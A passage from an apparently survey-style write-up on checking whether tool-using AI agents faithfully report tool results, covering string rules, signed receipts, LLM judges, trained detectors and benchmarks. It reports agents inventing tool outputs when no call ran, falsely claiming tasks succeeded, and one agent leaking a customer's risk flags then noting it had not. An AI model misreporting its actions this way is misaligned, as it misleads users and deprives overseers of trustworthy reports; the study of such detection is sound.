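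Elkoussy and Perez tested the rule on questions about where functions and classes are defined in 16 Python code repositories. With the default prompt, 49.7 percent of the answers from Qwen3.5-397B were correct but failed the rule, and none were both correct and grounded. The authors suspect the models were answering from memory. A stricter prompt required the models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse. More answers then passed, but for the larger models most of the gain came from refusals, which pass automatically because they contain no entities.

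They also compared the rule with an LLM judge that read the whole run. The two agreed on 77.6 percent of runs, but with a kappa of only 0.09. The rule accepted 20.9 percent of answers and the judge accepted 6.4 percent, so two graders handing out verdicts at random at those rates would agree on about 75.4 percent. This gives

κ = (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) ≈ 0.09.

Elkoussy and Perez conclude that passing the rule is necessary but not sufficient for the judge to accept an answer, so answers the judge accepts should also pass the rule. Their figures don't fit this well. If all the rates refer to the same runs, only about 2.5 percent of answers passed both, so the rule rejected more than half of the answers the judge accepted. False flags like the one on 4417 could partly explain this.

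Gurram tried a similar rule as a live filter, withholding any answer that contained a number found in no observation. The filter withheld GPT-4o-mini's answers 62 times. An unfiltered run had gone wrong on only 24 percent of those tasks, compared with 56 percent of all tasks, so the filter did worse than withholding answers at random. This was partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as reported values. The labels in this test came from the unreliable string rule, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but flagging list numbers is a defect regardless of the labels.

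### The right number for the wrong thing

A rule that searches all tool outputs can also pass a false claim, such as a claim that order 4417 totals 85.00 when that is the total of order 4471. Such misattributed numbers can make up most of the errors a checker has to find.

*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents, built on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on 540 questions from 2,163 company filings. A program gave each number in the agents' reports three separate verdicts. A number passes the value check if its digits and arithmetic match the source. It passes the binding check if it belongs to the company, quantity, period, unit and scope that the agent claims. It passes the support check if the cited source is authoritative and backs both the value and the binding.

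When asked how many shares of a games company the Point72 group held, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. It copied the number correctly from a filing, but that was one firm's holding, and the whole group held 2,854,645. Depending on the agent, 67.5 to 81.8 percent of failing claims were of this kind, with a correct value but a wrong binding. For questions about group totals, about 91 percent of claims passed the value check, but fewer than half passed the binding check.

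Zhu and colleagues define the checks in a way that raises these shares somewhat. Their value check ignores factors of a thousand, so an agent that reads $542 as $0.54 million passes the value check but fails the unit check. They also count correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs as a binding failure. Even so, a checker that only looks for matching digits would have accepted all of these claims.

Binding is easier for the shop, where the call's argument identifies the order and the field name identifies the quantity. It is harder when a reply discusses several orders and the program has to work out which one "it" refers to. Gurram's validator checks values against everything required for the task without tying each value to an entity. In a task that compares two products, it could presumably pass an answer that swaps their prices.

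### Signed tool receipts

All of these checks assume that the log is genuine. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, protects it by having the software that runs the tools sign a receipt for every call. For get_order(4417), the receipt would contain:

- an identifier, the tool's name, a timestamp and the duration of the call
- hashes of the arguments and of the output (a hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes)
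- the number of results, and facts extracted from the output, such as the status and the total
- a signature computed with a secret key.

The model has no access to the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that didn't run. In the formula as printed, the signature covers the identifier, the tool name, both hashes and the timestamp, but not the result count or the extracted facts, even though Basu says that changing the count invalidates the signature. Someone able to edit stored receipts could change those fields undetected unless the verifier extracts them again from the original output and checks that output against its hash.

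The harness gives the model each tool output with its receipt identifier. The model is prompted to tag every claim with a receipt and a type, such as direct output, inference or absence. The verifier finds the receipt, checks the signature, and compares the claim with the count and facts. For a claim of absence, the count must be zero. For an inference, the verifier checks only that the premises exist. Between 85 and 92 percent of replies included the tags, depending on the model, and the system treats the rest as ungrounded.

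Basu tested this on NyayaVerifyBench, a set of 1,800 scenarios in four languages. (The name refers to Nyāya, the Indian school of philosophy from which Basu takes the types of claim.) Of these, 600 are clean and 1,200 contain one of six kinds of planted error. The examples below translate them to the shop:

| Planted error | Example | Detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call that never ran | cites a carrier lookup that never took place | 94.2% |
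| False absence | "I found no orders", when the tool returned some | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | gives the total as 75.00 | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | "You have five orders", when the tool returned three | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as output | "The system shows DHL hasn't collected it" | 82.3% |
| Source never opened | cites a tracking page the agent didn't visit | 78.4% |

The system also wrongly flagged 4 percent of the clean scenarios. It added about 12 milliseconds per reply and needed no extra model calls, although checking a cited web page takes longer because the system has to fetch it again. Rules that only searched the text for suspicious patterns caught 35 percent of the errors.

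Basu gives the overall detection rate as 91 percent, but the six kinds are equally common and their rates average about 87 percent. The top rate is also a little surprising, because a lookup should catch every receipt that doesn't exist. The missed cases presumably come from an earlier step, such as the model's tagging. Basu planted the errors by editing correct replies, for example by changing a count from three to five, and such errors may be easier to catch than the mistakes agents make on their own.

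A valid receipt shows that a call ran and what it returned, so the clerk's mistaken "packed" would still have a valid receipt. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) signs receipts in a process separate from the agent. Maxwell notes that if a server falsely reports success, the receipt will be false but validly signed. *Notarized Agents* (2026) has the service that received the call sign the receipt instead. The agent's own software then can't forge it, but the customer still has to trust the service.

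A receipt also can't show that the output supports what the agent wrote. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks separately whether a record has been altered and whether it supports the claim. Its receipts tie each claim to an exact passage and to the run that produced it, and in 144 trials the verifier rejected every altered record. Its simple test of support accepts a claim if at least half of the claim's distinct words appear in the passage. In all 16 trials with misleading claims that shared enough words with their source, the test accepted the claim. For example, it would accept "order 4417 is not packed" based on a passage reading "order 4417 is packed". On a separate set of 20 cases, the word-overlap test accepted eight of 11 unsupported claims, while a version with added checks for numbers, names and contradictions accepted none.

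### Paraphrase, free text and omissions

Rules work best when the agent repeats a value in a predictable form, but agents can report the same action in many ways. "I've refunded you", "the money is on its way back" and "that's all sorted" may all claim a refund, and a pattern written for the first will miss the others. Maxwell tested how well text patterns combined with receipts catch claims of actions that lack support. They caught 30 percent of the false claims in a prepared set of 250 replies, and none of the 26 in a set of 60 replies from agents using live tools. Adding a small trained model raised both detection rates to about 96 percent, but it also wrongly flagged 38 percent of the honest replies in the live set.

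Tool outputs can be free text too. Suppose the shop's database returns a clerk's note that reads "box damaged, must be repacked before it goes out". The note has no status field to compare, and a program searching for "packed" will find it inside "repacked". Developers can avoid some of these problems by making tools return named fields, but they can't do that for a customer's email or a web page.

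A check that starts from what the answer contains can't detect omissions. If the refund tool returned an error and the agent writes only that order 4417 is packed, every value in the reply passes. Gurram's validator would catch this because it uses the request to list what the answer must include. It can build that list because the requests came from 38 templates. For open-ended requests, a person or a language model would have to write the list.

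The original log is enough to check whether an agent reported what a tool returned. Checking whether it should have made a different call requires the result of that call, and therefore tools that can be replayed. Gurram's figures reflect this difference. Of 1,040 runs scored both ways, the answer component alone accepted 49.4 percent and the full validator accepted 41.5 percent. A real shop usually can't run its calls again safely. Repeating get_order(4417) an hour later may return "shipped" because the parcel has since left, and repeating refund_order would send the customer a second refund.

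## Checking claims with language models and trained detectors

A language model can identify "that's all sorted" as a claim that a refund was issued, and it can tell "packed" from "repacked" in a clerk's note, so it can check much of the wording that a rule gets wrong. Developers can either prompt a general-purpose model to judge the recorded run or train a smaller model as a detector, which marks the words in an answer that the tool results don't support.

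Suppose the support agent has received the usual record for order 4417 and answers, "Your order is packed and will arrive on 12 June." A judge might return "partly unsupported" with the explanation that the record contains no delivery date. A detector would mark the words "will arrive on 12 June".

Many judges work claim by claim. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting hallucinations, the judge splits an answer a into a set of claims S(a), decides whether each one is supported, and computes

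faithfulness = |{c ∈ S(a) : c is supported}| / |S(a)|.

One of the two claims in the answer about order 4417 is supported, so the answer scores 0.5. *HalluScan*'s judge may use general knowledge as well as the supplied context. This is a mistake for tool reports, because the judge could accept "our records show that DHL is a German company" even if no record contains that fact.

Detectors are either encoder models, which read the whole exchange and label each token of the answer as supported or unsupported, or generative models, which list the unsupported passages. Both kinds need thousands of labelled examples, unlike a prompted judge.

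### What the judge has to see

A judge needs the tool definitions, the raw results and the full history. If the support agent offers to change a delivery address, the judge needs the list of tools to know whether the agent can do it. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, therefore gives its judge the same tool descriptions that the agent received. The judge agreed with people 86.9 percent of the time, compared with 95.1 percent agreement among three experts. A judge can be accurate even when it often disagrees with people. Gurram's validator agreed with annotators at a kappa of only 0.53 but was right in most of the disagreements.

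It's easy to ask a judge model for a check it can't perform. The judge prompt in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of agents in industrial settings, defines a hallucination partly as a statement that isn't grounded in the prompt, the observations or the available tools. The prompt has fields for the question, a characteristic answer, the agent's thinking and the agent's response. Unless one of these also includes the observations, the judge has to guess what they were.

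Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured how a judge's verdicts change when it sees less of the same run. They took recorded runs from four benchmarks and hid material in three ways: merging several calls into one larger action, showing only the final result of a sub-agent's work, or replacing the earlier history with a marker. Judges lost 31.0 percent of the verdicts that had been correct with the full record when calls were merged, 30.9 percent when the sub-agent's work was hidden, and 20.3 percent when the earlier history was replaced. Restoring the missing material recovered 85.5 percent of the lost verdicts.

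When merging calls made a judge lose a correct verdict, the judge gave either a wrong verdict or none. Judges that answered directly tended to give wrong verdicts, while judges that had to cite their evidence tended to abstain. With Gemini 3.7 Flash on one benchmark, the direct judge lost 18.3 percent of its correct verdicts and the evidence-citing judge lost 33.2 percent. The evidence-citing judge may still be the better choice, because a developer can follow up on an abstention but has no reason to follow up on a confident mistake. The benchmarks covered questions such as safety and whether a step was correct, so the rates could differ for reports of tool results.

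Even a complete log can mislead a judge if the tool describes its results badly. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) examined a research assistant for a historical archive. A search for 1920 matched 4,772 documents, but the tool fetched 20 and printed "Found 20 document(s)". Jeffries wrote 30 false answers based on wording like this, including one claiming that the archive held exactly 20 documents from that year, and showed each to three judges. The judges accepted the false answers in all 90 cases, but rejected them in all 90 when the tool's text stated its limits.

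Better wording helped much less when the answer gave a document's number as the number of a page scan. For ten such answers, judges accepted the answer in 18 of 30 verdicts with the original wording and in 14 of 30 with clear labels. Attaching a number to the wrong item is a binding error, like those Zhu and colleagues found.

The question the judge is asked also matters. Jeffries took 46 false answers written by agents and varied both the question and the evidence. Judges given only the tool output accepted 96 percent of the answers when asked whether they were supported and 98 percent when asked whether they were correct. When the missing facts were added, judges still accepted 61 percent as supported, but none as correct. Even when asked about correctness, a judge can find errors in the tool output only if it is given the missing facts.

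### ToolHACE

*ToolHACE* tests whether detectors can find errors that an agent makes after the right tool has returned its result. It contains 48,741 examples, of which 37,135 are for training and 11,606 for testing. The researchers started from ToolACE, a collection of 11,300 dialogues with tool calls, and sorted answers into five classes:

| Class | Meaning | Example for order 4417 |
| --- | --- | --- |
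| Correct | faithful and complete | "Your order is packed." |
| Answer mismatch | contradicts the tool result | "Your order has shipped." |
| Overgeneration | adds unsupported content | "It's packed, and DHL usually takes two days." |
| Missing tool | refers to an action no available tool can perform | "It's packed. Shall I book you a courier?" |
| Undergeneration | omits something the user asked for | gives the status but not the total, when asked for both |

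Each error has its exact words marked, except undergeneration, because an omission has no words to mark.

The errors come from three sources. One is a large model, GPT-OSS-120B, which edits correct examples. Some edits change the tool result but not the answer, so that the two no longer match. For example, if the record for order 4417 is changed from "packed" to "cancelled", the answer "packed" becomes wrong. Other edits delete fields from the result or add unsupported sentences to the answer.

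In another, a program edits the structured data directly. It replaces values with values of the same type from other calls, either at scattered places in the record or throughout one branch of it. It also deletes fields, so that values in the answer are no longer supported. A smaller model adds the sentences about tools that don't exist.

Models made the remaining errors on their own. Four small models answered 2,500 requests using recorded tool results, producing 9,163 usable answers. Two LLM judges labelled each answer, and GPT-4o reviewed every answer that both had flagged and 15 percent of those on which they disagreed.

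Detectors can sometimes find planted errors from surface clues, without checking the answer against its context. In the raw data, 99 percent of the missing-tool examples ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like", so a detector could have found them without reading the tool list. The researchers reworded these sentences and also put similar offers into correct examples, adding a tool that made the offer legitimate. Length was also a clue because overgenerated answers were long and undergenerated ones short. To remove it, the researchers kept such answers word for word and changed the context to make them correct. For instance, the sentence about DHL taking two days would become correct if the tool result included a two-day delivery estimate.

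Three models then checked the labels in the test set, and an example stayed if at least two of them approved it. This left 90.6 percent of the raw test set. But the models individually rejected only 0.3, 3.2 and 4 percent of the examples. Since removing an example takes two rejections, this check could have removed at most 3.75 percent. Either something else removed the rest of the missing examples or one of the figures is wrong.

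Ten people also reviewed 50 examples each. They agreed with the labels for 97 percent of correct and undergenerated answers, 96 percent of mismatches, 93 percent of overgenerated answers and 90 percent of missing-tool answers. Most disagreements were over borderline cases, such as whether an offer of further help counts as unsupported content. The reviewers could see the labels they were checking, which made their task easier than finding errors from scratch.

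### How well detectors mark the wrong words

*ToolHACE* scores detectors on flagging answers that contain an error and on marking the wrong words. Both scores use F1, which combines precision (how much of what the detector marked was wrong) with recall (how much of what was wrong it marked). A marked passage counts only if it overlaps closely enough with the labelled one:

overlap = characters in both passages / characters in either passage ≥ 0.75.

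This is strict for short errors. If the wrong word is "shipped" and a detector marks "has shipped", the overlap is 7 of 11 characters, or about 0.64, so the detector gets no credit.

| Detector | Marking the words | Flagging the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 65.8 | 65.0 |
| Kimi 2.6, prompted | 67.8 | 65.9 |
| ModernBERT-large, trained on document data | 44.2 | 60.3 |
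| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on document data | 44.3 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-UHead, trained on *ToolHACE* | 31.2 | 91.2 |
| ModernBERT-large, trained on *ToolHACE* | 64.7 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on *ToolHACE* | 79.0 | 95.4 |

The best detector is a model with only 2 billion parameters, trained on the dataset. The comparison overstates its advantage over the prompted models, which had instructions to flag unsolicited offers of further help, even though the researchers had deliberately put legitimate offers into correct examples. A model that followed the instructions would therefore have raised false alarms. The prompted models were also not among the strongest available in late 2026.

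Adding five worked examples to the prompt made little difference to the three models' word-marking scores, with changes ranging from +0.3 to −2.0 points. The paper's table doesn't show the sharp fall described in its text. The trained Qwen model scored 93.3 on undergeneration, compared with 37.8 to 58.1 for the prompted models, although the text describes undergeneration as a weakness even for trained models.

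The "document data" in the table is RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries that models wrote from supplied documents or tables. Detectors trained on it transferred poorly, especially to contradicted values. For marking the words in answer mismatches, Qwen3.5-2B scored 22.1 when trained on RAGTruth and 71.8 when trained on *ToolHACE*. Detecting that a paragraph adds something to its source is apparently a different task from detecting a wrong value in one field of a record.

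Another detector, trained on the question-answering dataset PsiloQA, had an average flagging score of 28.75. Flagging every answer would score about 28.7 on this test, so the PsiloQA detector had learned almost nothing useful about tool results.

A detector can be good at flagging replies that contain false claims but poor at locating the false words. The Llama detector scored 91.2 for flagging but only 31.2 for marking the words. That may be good enough to hold back a reply for review, but using the detector to delete false sentences automatically would often remove the wrong text.

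The word-marking scores somewhat overstate how well the detectors mark errors, because *ToolHACE* computes them only where the detector has named the right class of error. On a test labelled RU (presumably Russian), the trained Qwen model's flagging score fell from 95.4 to 46.6, but its word-marking score fell only from 79.0 to 73.8, because many of the errors it missed didn't count towards the second score.

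### Finding the first faulty step

When an agent's run is long, a developer also wants to know where an error began. Suppose the support agent calls get_order(4471) instead of get_order(4417), reads the total of 85.00, and tells the customer that order 4417 came to 85.00. The false statement appears at the end of the run, but the developer needs to fix the wrong call that caused it.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, define the responsible step by asking which correction would have saved the run. Let τ be the run, y(τ) its final answer and y* the correct answer. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that results from correcting step t and continuing from there. The responsible step is

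t* = min { t : y(τ) ≠ y* and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = y* }.

The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction turns a wrong answer into a right one. In practice, people labelled the steps by tracing each error backwards, helped by references that language models had drafted. The task is hard for people too, since their agreement on the responsible step was 77.9 percent before discussion.

The benchmark has 693 runs from seven agent frameworks, averaging 7.6 steps, and 443 of them contain a hallucination. GPT-5 did best at deciding which runs were faulty, with an F1 of 70.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at finding the responsible step, succeeding in 41.1 percent of the faulty runs, compared with 8.7 percent for random guessing. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3 percent on runs of up to five steps to 23.9 percent on runs of eleven or more.

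Showing the run to the judge one step at a time and stopping at the first error it reported raised GPT-5's step accuracy from 32.7 to 42.7 percent. It also increased input tokens from about 7,400 to 25,500 per run and made GPT-5 slightly worse at detecting whether a run was faulty.

These scores come from 2025 models on deliberately difficult cases. Liu and colleagues had four models judge every run and discarded the runs on which all four agreed, so the benchmark lacks the easy errors that also occur in ordinary use. They later tested three of those four models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, on the benchmark.

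*AgentHallu* also defines a hallucinated run as one with a wrong final answer, which is broader than misreporting a tool's output. In one example, a search result incorrectly stated that Sweden had won no bronze medals at the 1956 Summer Olympics, and the agent accepted it. The agent's claim was grounded in the search result but incorrect, and the benchmark attributes the error to the step where the agent relied on that result.

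The tool use category covers missing calls, wrong arguments, conflicts between parallel calls and unnecessary calls, so it has little bearing on misreporting. Five proprietary models found the responsible step in 11.6 percent of these cases on average, and the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in 19.4 percent. Misreported search results fall under the retrieval category, where Gemini 2.5 Pro found the responsible step in 45.1 percent of cases.

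*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents HaluCheck, a benchmark in English and Chinese that includes a more direct test. Its agent part, HaluAgent, takes real runs and plants one error in each: an unsupported premise in the agent's plan, a faulty call, or a misreading of what a tool returned, such as reporting author ID 8 when the database returned 5. A language model then rewrites the later turns to fit the error. The judge receives the tool definitions and the whole conversation, and has to mark the earliest faulty turn as the root and any later errors as its consequences.

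On the English test set, where guessing would score 50 percent, GPT-5.4 classified 72.4 percent of runs correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 72.3 percent. On the Chinese set, Gemini reached 64.6 percent, while the other thirteen models scored between 45.6 and 54.9 percent. People who inspected a sample of the planted errors accepted 92.2 percent of the English ones and 84.1 percent of the Chinese ones, so some may not have been errors.

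Qiu and colleagues measure localisation only on the faulty runs that the model has flagged:

root-turn accuracy = flagged faulty runs with the right turn / all flagged faulty runs.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's root-turn accuracy in English was 76.2 percent. This isn't comparable with the 41.1 percent in *AgentHallu*, because that figure also counts faulty runs that the judge passed. High root-turn accuracy also doesn't show that a model can detect faulty runs. Qwen3-30B-A3B had the highest in Chinese, at 68.1 percent, but did worse than guessing at separating faulty runs from clean ones. Averaged over the models, judges flagged 83.9 percent of the runs with a misread tool result and found the right turn in 51.6 percent of those. Multiplying the two rates suggests that judges flagged the run and found the right turn in roughly 43 percent of runs with a misread tool result.

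### Falsely claimed success

An agent can also say it has finished when it hasn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 customer-service runs by eight models on tau2-bench, a benchmark with airline, retail and telecom tasks. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those they claimed success in the closing message. The share of failures ending this way ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

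Advani asked five LLM judges whether the agent had completed its task and used AUROC to measure how well they separated false successes from real ones. AUROC is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.64, even when the judge received the full task specification. The best score came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. A simple classifier based on counts of words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks that weren't in its training data.

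Advani's explanation is that confident closing language sways the judges. Among runs in which the agent had failed, three of the judges gave failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 points lower when the run ended in a confident claim than when it ended in an admission of failure. This is a reason, when checking tool reports, to have the judge read the calls and results before the agent's account of them.

The labels limit what the study shows about tool reports. A failed run counts as a false success if its closing message contains wording such as "successfully" or "has been" and no apology, refusal or handover. If the support agent refunds the wrong order and truthfully reports the refund, the run would count as a false success, even though a judge that compares the report with the log should pass the report. A person read 100 of the labelled false successes and confirmed 92, but used the same broad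 definition.

Advani also reports that when each flags 10 percent of runs, the classifier finds 72 percent of false successes and the best judge only 13 percent. This comparison is unfair to the judge because false successes make up a much larger share of its sample. That share equals the flag rate times precision, divided by recall, which gives about 7 percent for the classifier's sample (0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72) and about 45 percent for the judge's (0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13). At 45 percent, even a perfect judge that flags 10 percent of runs can find only about 22 percent of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on this share, so the difference between the samples doesn't explain the gap between 0.83 and 0.64.

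A second experiment used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated phone and web apps. The judges reached an AUROC of only 0.54, but every run in the test had failed. The test compared agents that falsely reported success with agents that admitted failure, and asked the judges whether each had completed its task. The right answer was always no, so a judge that was always correct would score 0.5. The classifier's 0.95 on the same benchmark shows that it can predict whether a failing agent will admit failure, which is a different task from distinguishing true claims of success from false ones.

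The classifier takes about one millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge. But half of its flags at the 10 percent rate were false alarms, and its AUROC fell to 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or vice versa. A company could train it on its own data and then use it to choose which conversations a person reads.

Language-model judges can do well when the question is narrow and they can see the tool call. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent had to email the staff handbook to a new employee. Its message mentioned an attached handbook, but the tool call contained no attachment. The judge had a specific criterion to check and detected the discrepancy.

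### Planted errors and natural ones

Most of the scores for trained detectors come from planted errors, which may differ from the ones agents make. *ToolHACE* compares how often each type of error occurs in its planted examples and in the answers of small models:

| Error | Share of natural errors | Share of planted errors | Natural minus planted (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undergeneration | 32.7% | 22.2% | +10.5 |
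| Overgeneration | 29.8% | 35.0% | −5.2 |
| Missing tool | 23.3% | 32.2% | −8.9 |
| Answer mismatch | 14.2% | 10.6% | +3.6 |

The paper describes the two distributions as closely aligned, though about 14 percent of the planted errors would have to change type to match the natural distribution. More importantly, planted and natural errors of the same type may still differ. A planted mismatch may use a value from an unrelated call, whereas a real agent might confuse two orders in the same conversation, which is probably harder to notice.

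The natural labels are also less reliable than the planted ones. The judges that assigned them saw no tool definitions and at most 2,500 characters of each tool result, so an accurate claim about a later part of a long result could look invented. Their prompt defined "missing tool" as any factual content the tool response did not support, so the 32.2 and 23.3 percent figures measure different things.

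Qiu and colleagues tested the resemblance more directly by comparing 14 models' scores on the English part of HaluAgent with their scores on the natural errors in *AgentHallu*. The correlation was 0.87 for recall and 0.69 for F1, but only 0.17 for accuracy, so how well a model separated faulty runs from clean ones on planted errors hardly predicted how well it did so on natural ones. The high correlation for recall may mean only that models inclined to flag runs do so on both benchmarks. They also trained two Qwen3 models on HaluCheck data, which improved the models' scores on HaluCheck's own tests but lowered them on *AgentHallu*.

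Judges may also favour models from their own family. *ToolHACE* used GPT-OSS-120B both to write errors and to check labels, and HaluCheck had each of its three error-writing models score all the samples, including those it had written. Requiring agreement between models from different companies reduces the risk. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5 for this bias when it graded explanations of errors. Its scores for GPT-5's explanations differed from human scores by 0.15 points on a five-point scale, about the same as for other models. However, GPT-5 had a human-written explanation to compare with, which leaves less room for favouritism than an open-ended verdict.

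Jeffries avoided the problem by never using a judge from the same vendor as the model it assessed. With the original tool wording, the judges still accepted 92 to 95 percent of the agents' false claims about search coverage, totals and estimated values.

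## Results the tools did not return

How often an agent misreports a tool result depends mostly on whether the call ran and what it returned. An agent rarely invents a value when it has a short, complete record in its context. It does so much more often when no call ran, or when the tool reported success but returned nothing usable. Agents also tend to leave out rows when they write out long tables.

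### When no call ran

An agent may tell a customer that an order shipped this morning even though the tool log is empty. Gurram tested 13 models on simulated tools, using a rule to flag runs in which no tool had returned any output but the answer still asserted a tool's result or a completed action. The flagged share ranged from 0 percent for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5 percent for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B; it was 38.5 percent for Gemini-2.0-Flash.

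These rates are probably too low, because the rule missed about a third of the runs that an LLM judge flagged among the 734 runs without a tool call. Some of the missed answers contained only unfilled placeholders, which the judge columns below don't count as inventions. The judge also flagged 96.4 percent of the runs that the rule flagged, but Gurram treats the judge's labels as provisional because no person has checked them yet.

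| Model | Runs with no tool call | Invented a result, share of those runs (judge) | Invented a result, share of all runs (judge) | Share of all runs (rule) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 95% | 69% | 65.5% | 38.5% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 77% | 48.5% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39% | 67% | 26.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 40.5% | 57% | 23.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 24% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
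| GPT-4.1-mini | 15% | 93% | 14.0% | 11.0% |

A model's overall rate of invented results is how often no call runs multiplied by how often the model invents a result when that happens. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini have almost the same overall rate for opposite reasons. GPT-4o-mini often ended a run without a call, but then usually refused, gave an empty answer or left a placeholder. GPT-4.1-mini nearly always got a call through, but it invented a result in 28 of the 30 runs where it didn't. A developer who trusts GPT-4.1-mini because it calls its tools reliably would learn little from ordinary use about what it does when no call runs.

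Most of these inventions happened because of how the harness worked. It used a prompted loop like ReAct's, in which the model writes its calls as plain text. Such a harness normally sets a stop sequence, a string at which the software halts generation, so that the model can't write past the call, but this one didn't. After requesting get_order(4417), a model could go on to write a "Final Answer:" line with whatever status it expected. The parser gave priority to final answers, so it ended the run without executing the call. In 462 of the 469 proprietary-model runs where no tool call was executed, the model had written an action and a final answer together.

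So the models had mostly requested the tool, and a better harness would have given them a real record before they answered. Gurram suggests adding a stop sequence, rejecting any final answer that follows an unexecuted action, or using native function calling, in which the model emits calls in a dedicated format. With native function calling, Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in 93.5 percent of runs, up from 61 percent. These figures don't measure how often it invented results, but if it still did so in two thirds of the runs without a call, the rate of invented results would fall from 26 percent to about 4 percent.

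The runs in the table come from the experiment in which Gurram replaced an argument of the first tool call with a wrong one. That change can't explain the invented results, because these runs had no executed call to alter. Gurram's validator also classed about 51 percent of Gemini-2.0-Flash's runs as fabricated both with and without the altered arguments. Using simulated tools doesn't seem to matter much either. In a pilot with four OpenAI models and 320 pairs of runs, the models answered confidently without a successful tool call in 13.8 percent of runs with simulated tools and 11.6 percent with real ones.

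Inventing results can make a model look robust. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, Gemini-2.0-Flash appeared to reject 95 percent of the wrong arguments, but it had executed hardly any calls that a wrong argument could affect.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) rules out the parser problem by first asking the model whether to call a tool, then running any valid call, and only then requesting a final answer. The benchmark has 750 tasks that need a tool, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The 19 models in the main comparison still skipped the call in 11.8 to 28.5 percent of these tasks. These rates are upper limits on how often the models invented a tool's result, because they include every answer without an executed call, even refusals and answers from memory that don't mention a tool.

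Two other models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, never produced a valid executed call on these tasks. In several cases they still wrote "Per [tool name]" followed by plausible values. Soni notes that the parser may have lost some of mistral-7b's calls, so glm-4-9b is the clearer example.

The forum post *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts* shows how such an answer can start in the model's reasoning. Its author asked Qwen3 32B for Apple's current share price without giving it any tools. The model's reasoning included the false claim that it had a tool called get_stock_price, and the model then answered $193.67. The post reports false claims of tool use in 0 to 16.7 percent of trials for five models, but each condition had only 6 to 14 trials, so 16.7 percent could be a single answer. The post concludes that the Llama models passed, although Llama 4 Scout had the same rate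 as Qwen3.

A log of successful calls can also lack the one call that a claim depends on. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes an agent booking flights through a web browser. The agent clicked the Pay button, and the tool's reply included an instruction to take a snapshot to see what had changed. The agent only waited, then said it could see a message confirming the payment. The next snapshot still showed the payment form. The agent clicked again and, without taking another snapshot, claimed to see the reservation details. It created two calendar events with flight numbers and a reservation number, and told the user that the booking was complete.

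A checker that only verifies that the agent used its tools would pass this run. In another run, a support agent sent a customer the internal risk flags on his account, then recorded in its notes that it had not revealed them. The evaluation does not report how often either kind of false claim occurred.

### When the answer miscopies the result

Soni's results suggest that models seldom add invented data to a short record they have received. Soni tested this with simulated tools that returned values contradicting what a model would probably guess, such as an unexpected share price. The 19 models added invented structured information, such as a date or status the tool hadn't returned, in 0.13 to 2.42 percent of the tasks that needed a tool. The lowest rate represents a single answer.

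More often, the model called the tool but didn't use the returned value in its answer. This happened in 0.67 to 5.48 percent of tasks for 17 of the models, and in 11.17 and 30.43 percent for the two Llama-3.1 models. The detection rule also counts answers that leave the value out, so not all of these answers replaced it with a remembered one. The problem was most common in finance, where a rule-based classifier put the median rate at 12.24 percent, compared with 0.68 percent in cybersecurity. Models have probably seen many share prices during training, so they can answer with a remembered price instead of the one the tool returned, whereas they have no remembered total for order 4417.

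A table of fifty flights gives a model many more values to get wrong. Hoang measured this in *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper, using data from a deployed travel agent. The study's 200 trials covered 50 searches, with the results of each delivered in four ways. In three of them, the model received the list of flights and rewrote it as a Markdown table, a block of JSON, or output forced to fit a schema. In the fourth, the software sent the flights straight to the user's screen alongside the model's text.

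The model received a fixed instruction to present the list, and no customer question, so it could not make errors by misunderstanding a request. Its errors included wrong times, shortened names and missing rows, and none produced an error message. When the model rewrote the flights in three formats, the average scores for reproducing the fields were 0.87 to 0.89, which Hoang describes as 11 to 13 percent of cells corrupted. Forcing the output to fit a schema didn't noticeably improve the score, presumably because a schema can require a departure time but can't ensure that it is correct. Sending the flights directly, without a model rewriting them, necessarily scored 100 percent and was 3.8 times faster than Markdown.

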